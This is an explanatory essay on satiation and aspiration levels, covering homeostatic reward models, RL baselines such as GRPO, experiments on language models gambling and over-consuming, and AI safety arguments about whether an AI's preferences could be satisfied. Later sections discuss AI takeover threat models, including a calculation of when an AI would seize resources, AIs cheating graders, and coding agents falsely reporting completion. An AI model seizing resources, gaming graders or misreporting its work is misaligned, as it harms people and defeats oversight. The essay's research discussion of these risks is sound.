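|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 short | 6 short | 64 |
| 2 | 6 short | 2 short | 32 |
| 3 | 2 short | 2 over | 0 |
| 4 | 2 over | 6 over | −32 |

The fourth drink is a punishment even if it is free and takes no effort, so this animal has a reason to refuse it.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes its discounted rewards also minimizes its total discounted distance from the set point. The result depends on discounting. Without it, the reward lost by moving away from the set point would equal the reward gained by returning, so an animal could wander dangerously far with no net loss, provided it came back. Discounting gives it a reason to move back toward the set point as soon as possible. In one simulation, an agent that started 30 units from the set point, with no knowledge of what was good for it, never went further than 40 units away in a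 million steps.

An animal with a fixed target can still learn new ways to reach it. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after the same signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop largely disappeared because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the first day without alcohol, the signal alone made their temperature rise above normal, even though their target temperature had not changed.

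The limit is only as reliable as the rest of the reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste before their bodies have absorbed it, so saccharin can seem nourishing. To explain overeating, they add a bonus T for very tasty food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

In the example above, an animal that is already at its set point loses 1 by eating one more unit, then 3, 5, 7 and 9. With a bonus of 10 per unit, it stops after five. With a larger bonus it would eat more but still stop, because each unit raises the drive by more than the last. If each unit instead raised the drive by 1, any bonus above 1 would make the animal eat forever. The model needs some such bonus to explain why Berridge's dogs kept eating although they were fed through a vein. Without it, they should have found eating unpleasant once they were past the set point.

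The set point also has to stay fixed. Suppose it updated like an adaptation level, moving halfway to the animal's actual level after each meal, and tasty food always took the animal 5 units above it. The set point would then rise by 2.5 units per meal without end, and the animal's level would rise with it.

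## Moving baselines in AI training and in trained models

Engineers who train AI systems often subtract a moving baseline from the rewards, sometimes updating it by the same rule used for the adaptation level. After a system's average reward rises from 5 to 10, a reward of 8 counts as a failure, though it used to count as a success. The baseline is part of the program that adjusts the system during training, so it doesn't show that the system gets used to success or that training makes it insatiable. Researchers have to study the trained system itself to find out what goals, if any, it has.

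### Why a baseline leaves the goal of training unchanged

Many current training methods build on an algorithm that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The system tries an action and receives a reward. The training program then changes the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward. On average, these changes follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the expected reward fastest:

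∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

J is the expected reward, and the sum runs over all possible actions. For each action a, π(a) is the probability that the system takes it, r(a) is its reward, and ∇log π(a) is the change in the weights that makes a more likely.

Subtracting a baseline b from every reward removes b × Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) from this sum. Since π(a) × ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the removed term is b times the gradient of the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the policy gradient stays the same. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action the system just took.

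Suppose one weight determines whether a system picks A, for a reward of 10, or B, for a reward of 8. Each currently has a 50% probability, and raising the weight makes A more likely. In a standard setup, ∇log π is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Baseline | Change in the weight after trying A | Change after trying B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 9, the average reward | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
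| 100 | −45 | +46 | +0.5 |

Without a baseline, trying B makes B more likely, because 8 is a positive reward. The system learns to prefer A only because A's larger reward wins out over many tries. With the average reward as the baseline, every try moves the weight in the right direction. With a baseline of 100, every result falls far short, yet the average change is still +0.5. A good baseline therefore makes learning less noisy, but it doesn't change what the system is learning to do. (It can still affect how a system explores on the way, as an aspiration level did for Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents.)

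*Reward Centering* (2024) applies the same idea to tasks that never end, by subtracting the average reward so far from each new reward. Suppose a system earns an average of 10 per step and discounts later rewards by 1% per step. The value of every situation then includes the same amount, about 10/0.01, or 1,000, while a good situation may be worth only 5 more than a bad one. Centering removes the 1,000, which makes the difference of 5 easier to learn. When the researchers added a constant to all the rewards in a problem, standard methods did much worse and centered ones were unaffected.

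*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several algorithms and found that it raised rewards on average in simulated physics tasks and Atari games. The simplest version it describes updates the average reward by the same rule as the adaptation level. Like a fixed aspiration level, centering doesn't change which course of action is best, unless the system can end the task. Subtracting a positive amount from the reward for every step would then make finishing early more attractive.

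### Grading answers against each other

Developers of language models often use a baseline that comes from the model's other answers to the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, to train a model for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

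Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Earlier methods needed a second network to predict the expected reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO uses less computation because it does without this network.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so their scores are −1, −1, +1 and +1. After more training, the rewards might be 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. The average is now 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which gives the same scores. The model now earns almost all of the possible reward instead of half, but the pressure to improve is as strong as before. Rewards of 0.999 and 0.9999, the cauldron agent's chances of success with and without its helpers, would also produce the same scores. The pressure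 disappears only when all the answers earn the same reward, because every score is then zero.

When right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the scores depend on how rare each kind of answer is.

| Right answers out of 8 | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A single mistake among eight answers therefore gets a much larger penalty than each mistake does when there are four. Training still slows down as the model improves, because mistakes become rare. A model that is right 99% of the time gets all eight answers right in about 92% of groups and learns nothing from those groups.

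Dividing by the standard deviation, unlike subtracting the average, can change what training aims for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives more weight to questions that the model gets almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and another variant, DAPO, skips groups in which all the answers earn the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three methods as different uses of the group's standard deviation.

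GRPO limits how far the model can change in a single update and penalizes it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, but these restraints don't come from the baseline.

### Relentless training can produce a model that stops

Suppose a developer rewards summaries for being close to 100 words long. In every group, GRPO favors the summaries that come closest, until they are all exactly 100 words. The resulting model writes 100 words and stops. If the developer rewards length instead, the same method produces longer and longer summaries. The summaries stop getting longer only if the reward has a point of satiation, and the baseline doesn't affect whether it does. Similarly, the occasional pushes in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory lead Ana to a 40-hour week if that is what she likes best.

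When all of a model's answers earn the same reward, the pressure disappears and the model stops changing. That doesn't mean it is satisfied, and it will keep giving the same answers for as long as people ask. Similarly, a teacher who grades on a curve gives some pupils low marks however well the class does, and the marks alone don't show whether any pupil feels she has learned enough.

The finished model also doesn't include the baseline, and it has no record of its average reward during training. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so if a language model gets used to gains or raises its targets, it must do so within a conversation, by responding to the text. It could have learned to do this from human writing, which is full of people who do both. In the following experiments, the rewards are part of the conversation's text and don't change the weights.

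### Values that depend on the alternatives

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested whether language models judge a reward by comparing it with others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral did five gambling tasks that other researchers had designed for people. In one task, eight slot machines came in fixed pairs, which paid about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose between the machines in each pair 15 times, and after each choice it saw what both would have paid. It then chose between machines from different pairs, without seeing the results.

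The $21 machine pays more than the $18 machine, but it was the worse one in its pair, while the $18 machine was the better one in another pair. Someone who had learned only which machine usually paid more in each pair would therefore choose the $18 machine. People often make this mistake.

Some choices set the better machine of one pair against the worse machine of the same pair or another pair. The machine that is better in its own pair actually pays more in 10 of these 16 cases (62.5%). The models chose it 72% of the time, and 93% of the time when the prompt also pointed out after each round which machine had paid more. Across all five tasks, these comparisons raised the models' accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered it from 77% to 73% in the final test.

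The bias did not appear everywhere. With the plain prompt it was significant in two of the five tasks, and with the added comparisons in four. Hayes and colleagues estimated its size with the formula

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value is the reward's position between the lowest and highest rewards the model has seen in the task, and the relative value is its position among the rewards in the current round. With two machines, the higher reward has a relative value of 1 and the lower one 0, much like the range score in Parducci's theory. The average weight on relative value, ω, was 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons, so absolute value had more weight in both cases.

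Even a small ω can change a choice. Ignoring random variation, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and the $21 machine 0.29. With ω at 0.13, the model assigns each machine a value of about 0.25. With ω at 0.26, it assigns 0.37 to the $18 machine and 0.21 to the $21 machine.

Moving baselines in training are probably not the cause of the bias. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a model trained only to predict text. It chose the better machine of a pair 61% of the time with the plain prompt, which is about the ideal rate, and 91% of the time when the prompt included the comparisons. So text prediction alone can produce a strong bias, at least if the prompt encourages it. In an earlier study by the same team, asking models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing removed nearly all of the bias.

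This is the closest parallel here to human adaptation levels, since a model values the same $18 more or less depending on what appeared next to it. But the results only cover which option a model chooses. The models couldn't stop playing, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped at any amount.

### Do language models raise their targets after winning?

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on gambling tasks in which the models could stop. They use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behavior, without claiming that the models feel craving.

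In one experiment, each model started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%. Each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, so the best strategy was not to play. Depending on the model, they went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could choose their bets.

Models that chose their own bets raised the share of their balance they bet by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss. Some of the increase after losses is automatic, because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. For models with fixed $10 bets, the share rose by 10% after a loss. The rest looks more like trying to win money back than like ambition growing with success.

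A second experiment measured targets more directly. In each round, models could take their money and leave or choose one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. Some prompts included an instruction to set a target, some an instruction to maximize reward, some both and some neither.

| Prompt | Games in which the model raised a target | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Without an instruction to set a target | 11–17% | about 19% |
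| With an instruction to set a target | 48–50% | about 36% |

The first column includes some loose phrases, such as wanting to "reach" a certain balance, as targets. When Lee and colleagues counted only explicit targets, models raised them in 25% to 37% of games with the instruction and almost never without it. In one game, after doubling its money to $200, GPT-4o mini set a target of at least $500 to have a buffer for later rounds.

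This count includes any increase during play, and many of the increases did not follow a success. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted only the increases made after a model's balance had reached its target. The four commercial models still made these more often when the prompt had told them to set a target. So models do sometimes raise a target because they have reached it, as Hoppe's participants did in Berlin. The slot machine prompt may explain part of this, since it repeated the instruction to set a target in every round, which could encourage a model to name a new figure.

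In this experiment, telling models to set a target led to more bankruptcies, while telling them only to maximize their reward made no difference. A model that starts with $100 and aims for $150 has to gamble to get there, even though gambling loses money on average. A target restrains an agent only once the agent has reached it, and in a losing game most players never do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was down to $66 and kept playing to get back to at least $100.

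Lowering their targets did not always make the models more careful either. In some responses after a loss, the model switched its goal from making a profit to getting the original money back, then used the new goal to justify a much larger bet. Gemma 2 raised its targets in 35% of games with the instruction and in none without it, but it went bankrupt about equally often either way.

The models may have been imitating gamblers in their training text. Lee and colleagues tested whether models copy from the prompt by adding an example game in which a player made larger and larger bets. Compared with an example of cautious play, this clearly raised bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of commercial model and betting rule. That is evidence against simple copying from the prompt, but a model could still have learned gamblers' behavior during training or could imitate its own earlier bets.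 Free betting raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 22 percentage points across five models, but by only 8 points when the models were told that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. Llama 3.1 still went bankrupt in 47% of games with this advice, compared with 82% without it.

Other research suggests that newer models would be less likely to gamble at all. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. When the gamble was worth less on average, GPT-4o mini still chose it 54% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2, 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9% for Grok 4.3. These were simple choices, though, without a target to reach or a run of losses to recover from.

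A model's behavior can also stay the same throughout a long session. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 gamble while playing different characters. When it played a poor person, the risks it took had almost no correlation with the number of rounds played (0.03), whereas a person who adapted to winning would probably change their behavior over time. The study concludes that the character and the model's training shaped its behavior far more than its wins and losses did.

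### Keeping two quantities near a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether language models can pursue a goal that has a limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were given several simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps each. In one task, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target. At each step it read the current level and chose how many potatoes to consume. Consuming potatoes raised the level, and random changes pushed it up or down. The model also read a reward after each step, and too much of the quantity was as bad as too little. Both models mostly kept the quantity close to its target.

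Some runs with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, went badly wrong. The table shows how the second quantity changed in GPT-4o mini's most extreme run.

| Step | Amount consumed | Distance above the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 0 | 10,978 |

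To correct this, the model only had to consume nothing and wait. The first quantity stayed near its target, so the model could evidently still manage one of the two. Other runs ended with the second quantity 131 and 227 above its target. In the run that ended at 131, GPT-4o mini had let the excess fall from 48 to 31 before it began consuming again. Claude 3.5 Haiku also overshot, in one case while consuming only 0 or 7 at a time.

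Another task had no target. The models could collect ten units per step, divided between two goods with diminishing marginal value, and the best strategy was to keep the totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, then collected only the first good and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a run where it had been told in the prompt that balancing was beneficial. So diminishing marginal value in the stated rewards did not reliably stop a model from collecting far more of one good than the other.

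It is unclear how common these failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the runs they describe to illustrate different kinds of failure, and they give no overall scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account written with Datta Gupta, they write that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models that started to escalate usually did not recover.

### Maximizing or repeating a pattern

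Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations for the escalation:

- **Self-imitation.** Language models predict how a text continues, so a model may start to follow the pattern of its own earlier actions instead of the instructions.
- **A default to maximization.** When a model is uncertain, it may fall back on the assumption that more is better, perhaps because of reinforcement learning.
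- **Adding up rewards.** If training adds different rewards together at fixed rates, a model can often do well by pursuing one and neglecting the rest. It might carry this habit over to tasks where balance matters.
- **Drift in long, repetitive tasks.** The model's internal state may gradually shift towards more extreme behavior. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to stress or boredom in people, but warn against taking the comparison too literally.

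The most extreme run fits self-imitation better than maximization. From step 31, GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units, and it was still adding 5 at a time when it reached 325. The supply was unlimited, so an agent maximizing consumption could have requested a million units at once. A model continuing a number sequence would keep adding 5, as GPT-4o mini did. Self-imitation would also explain why some runs fell into cycles that maximized nothing, such as repeatedly consuming 2, 3 and 4 units. But it doesn't explain the first excessive action or why the pattern so often favored larger amounts.

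The success with a single quantity is some evidence against a general default to maximization, because such a default should have caused problems there too. But the default might appear only in harder tasks. The failures could also be due mainly to a lack of ability, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open.

*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposed testing whether self-imitation causes the escalation by hiding the model's earlier actions and showing it only the current levels, which are all it needs to choose correctly. If the escalation stopped, self-imitation would be the likely cause. If the model saw a level of 400 and a target of 100 and still consumed more, the cause would have to be something other than copying its own actions.

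Self-imitation may also contribute to the gambling results. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that models continue a betting pattern instead of adjusting to their losses. The example game in Lee and colleagues' study doesn't rule this out, because it showed another player's bets rather than the model's own. A model that seems to have rising aspirations could then be continuing a sequence of rising bets, without necessarily wanting more at any step.

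### Tests of newer models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are small models from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. Studies of newer models have mostly used different tasks, and their results are mixed.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave models a goal in a simulated stock trading job and tested whether they stuck to it. Recent models kept to the goal better than earlier ones, but changing what came earlier in the context could still make them drift. This makes it plausible that newer models are also less prone to the kind of escalation seen in BioBlue, though perhaps not once it has begun.

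Some newer models hardly ever switch goals, even when they can. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models could keep their current goal or switch to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. Gershman's proposed agent would lose interest in a goal as it mastered it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed little sign of doing so.

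Agents from 2026 also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, to collect a set number of distinct, valid items. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition on the 100-item tasks. The benchmark records duplicate items and false reports of completion as well as the final count. An agent may stop after 80 of 100 items because it counted some twice or wrongly concluded that it was done, so stopping early doesn't necessarily mean it was satisfied with fewer.

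## Whether an AI's preferences could be satisfied

Nobody knows whether an AI far more capable than those coding agents could ever have enough, meaning that it would turn down more even if it had to give up nothing to get it. Researchers can't test this on today's models, so they argue about it mostly from theory. In these arguments, a system prefers an outcome if it reliably works towards it, whether or not the system feels anything.

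### Values as many small influences

In 2022 the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to have values. A shard is an influence on decisions that rewards have strengthened and that is active only in certain situations. In an example from *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a person sees a friend smile, which activates her brain's reward system and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such events she values friendship. Turner expects reinforcement learning to shape AI systems in a similar way.

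Turner's *Alignment allows nonrobust decision influences* breaks a liking for candy down into thousands of small rules. One might be that if a person's hunger is above 50, her blood sugar is below 6 and candy is within reach, she makes getting candy her next goal. The rules don't rank possible futures by how much candy they contain, so Turner thinks it makes no sense to talk of "maximizing" such a value.

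He illustrates the difference with two schoolboys. One cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, so if he is clever enough, he will look for ways to fool her. The other cares about working hard itself, so he has no reason to fool anyone, including himself. If he can think about his own thinking, he will avoid ideas that would trick him into slacking. Edge instantiation often exploits a gap between a score and what the score was meant to measure, so an AI like the second boy should be less prone to it.

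If Turner is right, an AI that valued smiling people might not cover the world with microscopic smiling faces, but it could still want as many smiling people as possible. Turner's article includes a rough program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time, adopts the first one that leads to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find another. It doesn't deceive itself about diamonds, but it always wants more of them. Turner himself writes that a superintelligent AI that mainly valued something like paperclips, and didn't care about people, would kill everyone.

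His argument does not depend on hedonic adaptation. The candy rule switches off because the person has eaten, which is satiation, and it would do so even if candy always tasted as good to her as it did the first time. A rule about diamonds needn't have a condition like hunger. Without one, only competing values could hold the agent back, and only while they need the same scarce resource. Ana has one body and 24 hours in a day, so an evening of cello practice costs her an evening's pay. An AI that can run many copies of itself could assign one to each value.

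### What might survive reflection

An AI that can examine and change itself might also reorganize its shards. Turner accepts that many such systems would end up maximizing a single score. For example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, but daydreams about dogs while it should be making diamonds, ends up with less of both. It could get more of both by adopting a consistent way of trading them off. Turner finds this less alarming than it sounds, because the agent's existing shards would determine the score. They would rule out a score that would foreseeably fill the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds. Critics answer that the shards may be too crude for the AI to foresee such outcomes, that the score might suit the AI but not people, and that competition could push AIs to adopt a score before they are ready.

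Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a related objection in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, arguing that the result depends heavily on how an AI settles its internal conflicts. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet people have dropped nuclear bombs. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of her. An AI whose limits apply only in some situations would face a similar choice. If it sought candy only when hungry, it might decide that candy matters only then, or that the hunger condition is an arbitrary obstacle to getting candy.

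In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter predicts that reflection will favor the one or few shards most closely tied to planning. The others would become urges to work around, like his own urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it. Turner writes that a shard can disappear if it conflicts directly with other powerful shards. If shards only compete for resources, he tentatively expects a compromise that divides the resources between them. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making diamonds and another for making staples. Dividing the comets this way would preserve both values but use up both kinds of comet. Competing values therefore seem to make an agent's pursuits more varied, but not much smaller.

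Turner reports that he later found evidence of several situation-dependent shards in a network trained to solve mazes. This somewhat supports his description of trained networks, but we can learn little from it about reflection, since a maze solver doesn't revise its own goals.

### One preference without a limit

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argue that limits on most of an AI's preferences wouldn't help much. They set out the argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe she stops thinking about oxygen, and she doesn't stockpile it at home. Her wish to make the world better has no such end point. If her overall preferences are the sum of the two, then

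total value = min(oxygen, enough) + w × improvements to the world,

where w is the weight she gives to improvements. Once she has enough oxygen, the first term stops growing, but she still prefers more improvements. By the same reasoning, an AI with a hundred satiable preferences and one insatiable one is insatiable.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a limited goal can absorb unlimited resources. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep increasing its certainty that the car was red and building defenses to stop anyone from painting it blue. They also expect messier goals to be harder to satisfy, because there are more chances for one to be open-ended. If an AI had 20 preferences and each had a 90% chance of being satiable, the probability that all 20 were satiable would be 12%. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes the chances are independent. If the same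 training gave every preference a limit, the probability could be far higher.

On one view, people who say they have no great ambitions are weak evidence of satiation, because they might still consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie granted wishes and honestly listed the side effects. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* points out that many seemingly lazy people grab all the resources they can in a board game, and suggests that such people mostly lack easy ways to get more in real life. This is a fair objection to judging people by their working hours. It is weaker against the 33-country lottery study, where the prizes took no effort. However, some people in that study said they wanted the top prize in order to help others, which fits the distinction between wanting oxygen and wanting to improve the world.

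### Weak, local and costly preferences

We can use the sum to predict whether an AI would want more if it could get it without risk, but not how much it would risk to get it. Suppose an AI gets 100 units of value from its present arrangement with people, which meets all its satiable preferences. If it tried to seize resources and succeeded, it would gain a further G units for its one open-ended preference. If it failed, it would have nothing. Trying has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 100/(100 + G).

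| Extra value from seizing resources (G) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

An AI with a weak open-ended preference would therefore leave people alone unless it was almost certain to win. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligence, which might well be almost certain to win.

A small weight also doesn't guarantee a small G. If every ton of matter added a billionth of a unit, the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10²¹ tons would add 6 trillion units. If each doubling of the amount of matter added a thousandth of a unit instead, going from one ton to the whole Earth would take about 72 doublings and add 0.07 units. Both preferences are insatiable, since more is always better, but only the first would make an AI gamble everything.

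Preferences can also be local in space or time. The AI with the red car has no use for distant stars except to protect the car or check its color, and if it only cares about the car until Friday, it needn't prepare for the distant future. Extra certainty is also worth little. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a thousandth of the car's value, so a small drawback, such as a slight chance of scratching the paint, would be enough to stop the AI. Without any drawback, it still has a reason to continue.

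An agent that holds back only because a goal takes too much effort or too many resources will stop holding back once that changes. As Yudkowsky and Soares note in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a smarter agent with more resources gets more done with the same effort.

A preference that pushes in the opposite direction is sturdier. Someone may always want more money and yet hate stealing, in which case her preferences are insatiable but she doesn't rob anyone. If too much of something is actually bad, the sum can even have a maximum. Say an AI gains 2 units for each degree of warmth but loses the square of the distance from a target of 10 degrees:

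value = 2x − (x − 10)²

The value is highest at 11 degrees, so the open-ended preference moves the stopping point by one degree but doesn't remove it. The rule that combining a satiable preference with an insatiable one gives an insatiable result holds when the satiable one merely levels off in value, as with the wish for oxygen. It can fail when the satiable preference is a homeostatic objective, but only if both preferences concern the same quantity. For example, a target temperature doesn't limit the pursuit of diamonds.

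Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have preferences that protect people. They compare our position to that of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone hates them, but they are endangered because people want land and wood, and too few care enough about the chimpanzees. Even an AI that could be fully satisfied might need a whole solar system first, and it would start by taking what it needed from the Earth.

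They call the argument about sums a simplification. Their underlying reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too hard, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They expect training to find the simpler one, at least in an AI able to cure cancer. They base this prediction on their reading of past research and offer no proof. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more optimistic that AIs with strange drives might reject chances to take power, but he thinks relying on this would be extremely dangerous.

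*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about agents that maximize a fixed score for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, virtually any such score leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make the score safe. An incompetent agent does little harm. For example, a coding agent at an electricity company that acts at random may cause minor problems, but nobody will accept its code.

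Satiation doesn't automatically get around this result. Marklund and colleagues allow outcomes to tie for the best score, as they would if many outcomes satisfied the agent completely. Their agent picks among tied outcomes using a fixed order unrelated to what people want. They do find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. But they assume that the agent maximizes, which shard theorists question.

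### Preferences that are cheap to meet

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers less ambitious preferences and compares them to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, as long as people can eat without lying or stealing. Almost anyone who had to steal to eat probably would. An AI might similarly have an unintended wish for something its developers could easily provide, such as a high score from a grader. If it can get that only by cheating, the developers have needlessly created a conflict.

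Redwood Research therefore suggests that developers consider giving AIs such things if the preference takes few resources to satisfy, the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously, and the policy wouldn't make the AI much less useful or more likely to develop ambitious goals of its own. An AI that already has most of what it wants has less to gain from disobeying, as in the table above. If it also has some wish to help, that wish might have more influence over its work once the other preference is satisfied.

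A hungry dog obeys its trainer more readily if obeying is how it gets food. But if the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby, hunger makes it less obedient. Redwood thinks the most important work for AIs, such as alignment research, resembles the second situation, because people can't easily check whether the work is any good.

The proposal wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, and Redwood concedes much of their case. A well-fed population that opposes its government has more time to organize a rebellion. Likewise, if an AI has one preference that is easy to satisfy and another that is ambitious, satisfying the easy one may leave the AI acting mainly on the ambitious one. Redwood doesn't expect the approach to work for AIs far more powerful than humanity, and aims instead to get trustworthy help from earlier ones.

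It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. When Redwood's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of small rewards for answering a question about the Stamp Act, the model mostly denied having such preferences, though in one conversation it accepted a donation to charity. The author was unsure how far to believe the model.

An AI that has enough might also become lazy and give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Developers could train it to try harder, but Redwood warns that this might cause "hedonic adaptation", so that nothing developers could easily provide would satisfy the AI any longer. This would be closer to raising the AI's aspiration level than to adaptation in the usual sense, because training would have changed what the AI wants, without the AI having got used to anything. The worry is plausible because, with a baseline like GRPO's, a reward that every answer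 receives cancels out, so the model learns only from the part of the reward that depends on its answer. Nobody has shown that this would make a model harder to satisfy, and Redwood suggests adjusting what the AI is given during or after training in case it does.

### Agents that aim for a number

Designers can try to build limits into an AI instead of hoping that training produces them. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that don't maximize anything about the state of the world. People give such an agent an "aspiration", which in the simplest case is a number that its result should equal on average. A satisficing agent in the usual sense accepts any plan that delivers at least that much, even one that delivers a thousand times more, but a SatisfIA agent treats overshooting the number as a miss too.

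One of the project's examples is a household robot that buys apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of getting there in time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before acting, the robot works out the lowest and highest average number of apples each choice could lead to.

| Choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
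| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose its aspiration is 2.5 apples. That lies within the range for the bus, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the robot can take the bus. If it reaches the market, it can get between 3 and 6 apples, and it sets its new aspiration a quarter of the way along that range:

new aspiration = 3 + ¼ × (6 − 3) = 3.75

The robot then buys one pack with a probability of three quarters and two packs otherwise. If the bus is late, the robot's aspiration becomes 0. The average over both cases is ⅔ × 3.75, or 2.5, as intended. The robot could instead choose between walking and staying at home, though neither range includes 2.5. It would walk and buy three apples with a probability of five sixths, and stay at home otherwise, which also averages 2.5.

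The project proves that this always works if the robot predicts the effects of its actions correctly and the original aspiration is achievable. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At the last step there is nothing left to get, so the aspiration is trivially met. At each earlier step, the robot chooses its probabilities so that the aspirations of the possible actions average out to the current one. When the robot passes an aspiration on, it keeps the aspiration's relative position in the range, which also preserves the average. By induction, the robot meets the target over the whole task.

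The robot's aspiration starts at 2.5 and rises to 3.75 or falls to 0, depending on luck. These changes cancel out on average, so the robot doesn't end up wanting more overall, unlike a person who aims higher after every success.

The guarantee covers only the average, so it allows some terrible plans. An agent that had to restore the Earth's temperature to its preindustrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with probabilities that made the expected temperature exactly right. The SatisfIA algorithm therefore uses moderate actions where it can. Since many plans usually meet an aspiration, the designers can also choose among them by general safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the world or how unfamiliar it is. People can specify a range instead of a single number, limit how much the outcome varies, or set targets for several things,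 such as apples, pears and money. For this last version, which resembles Selten's list of targets, the project has an algorithm that guarantees the averages fall within the permitted set.

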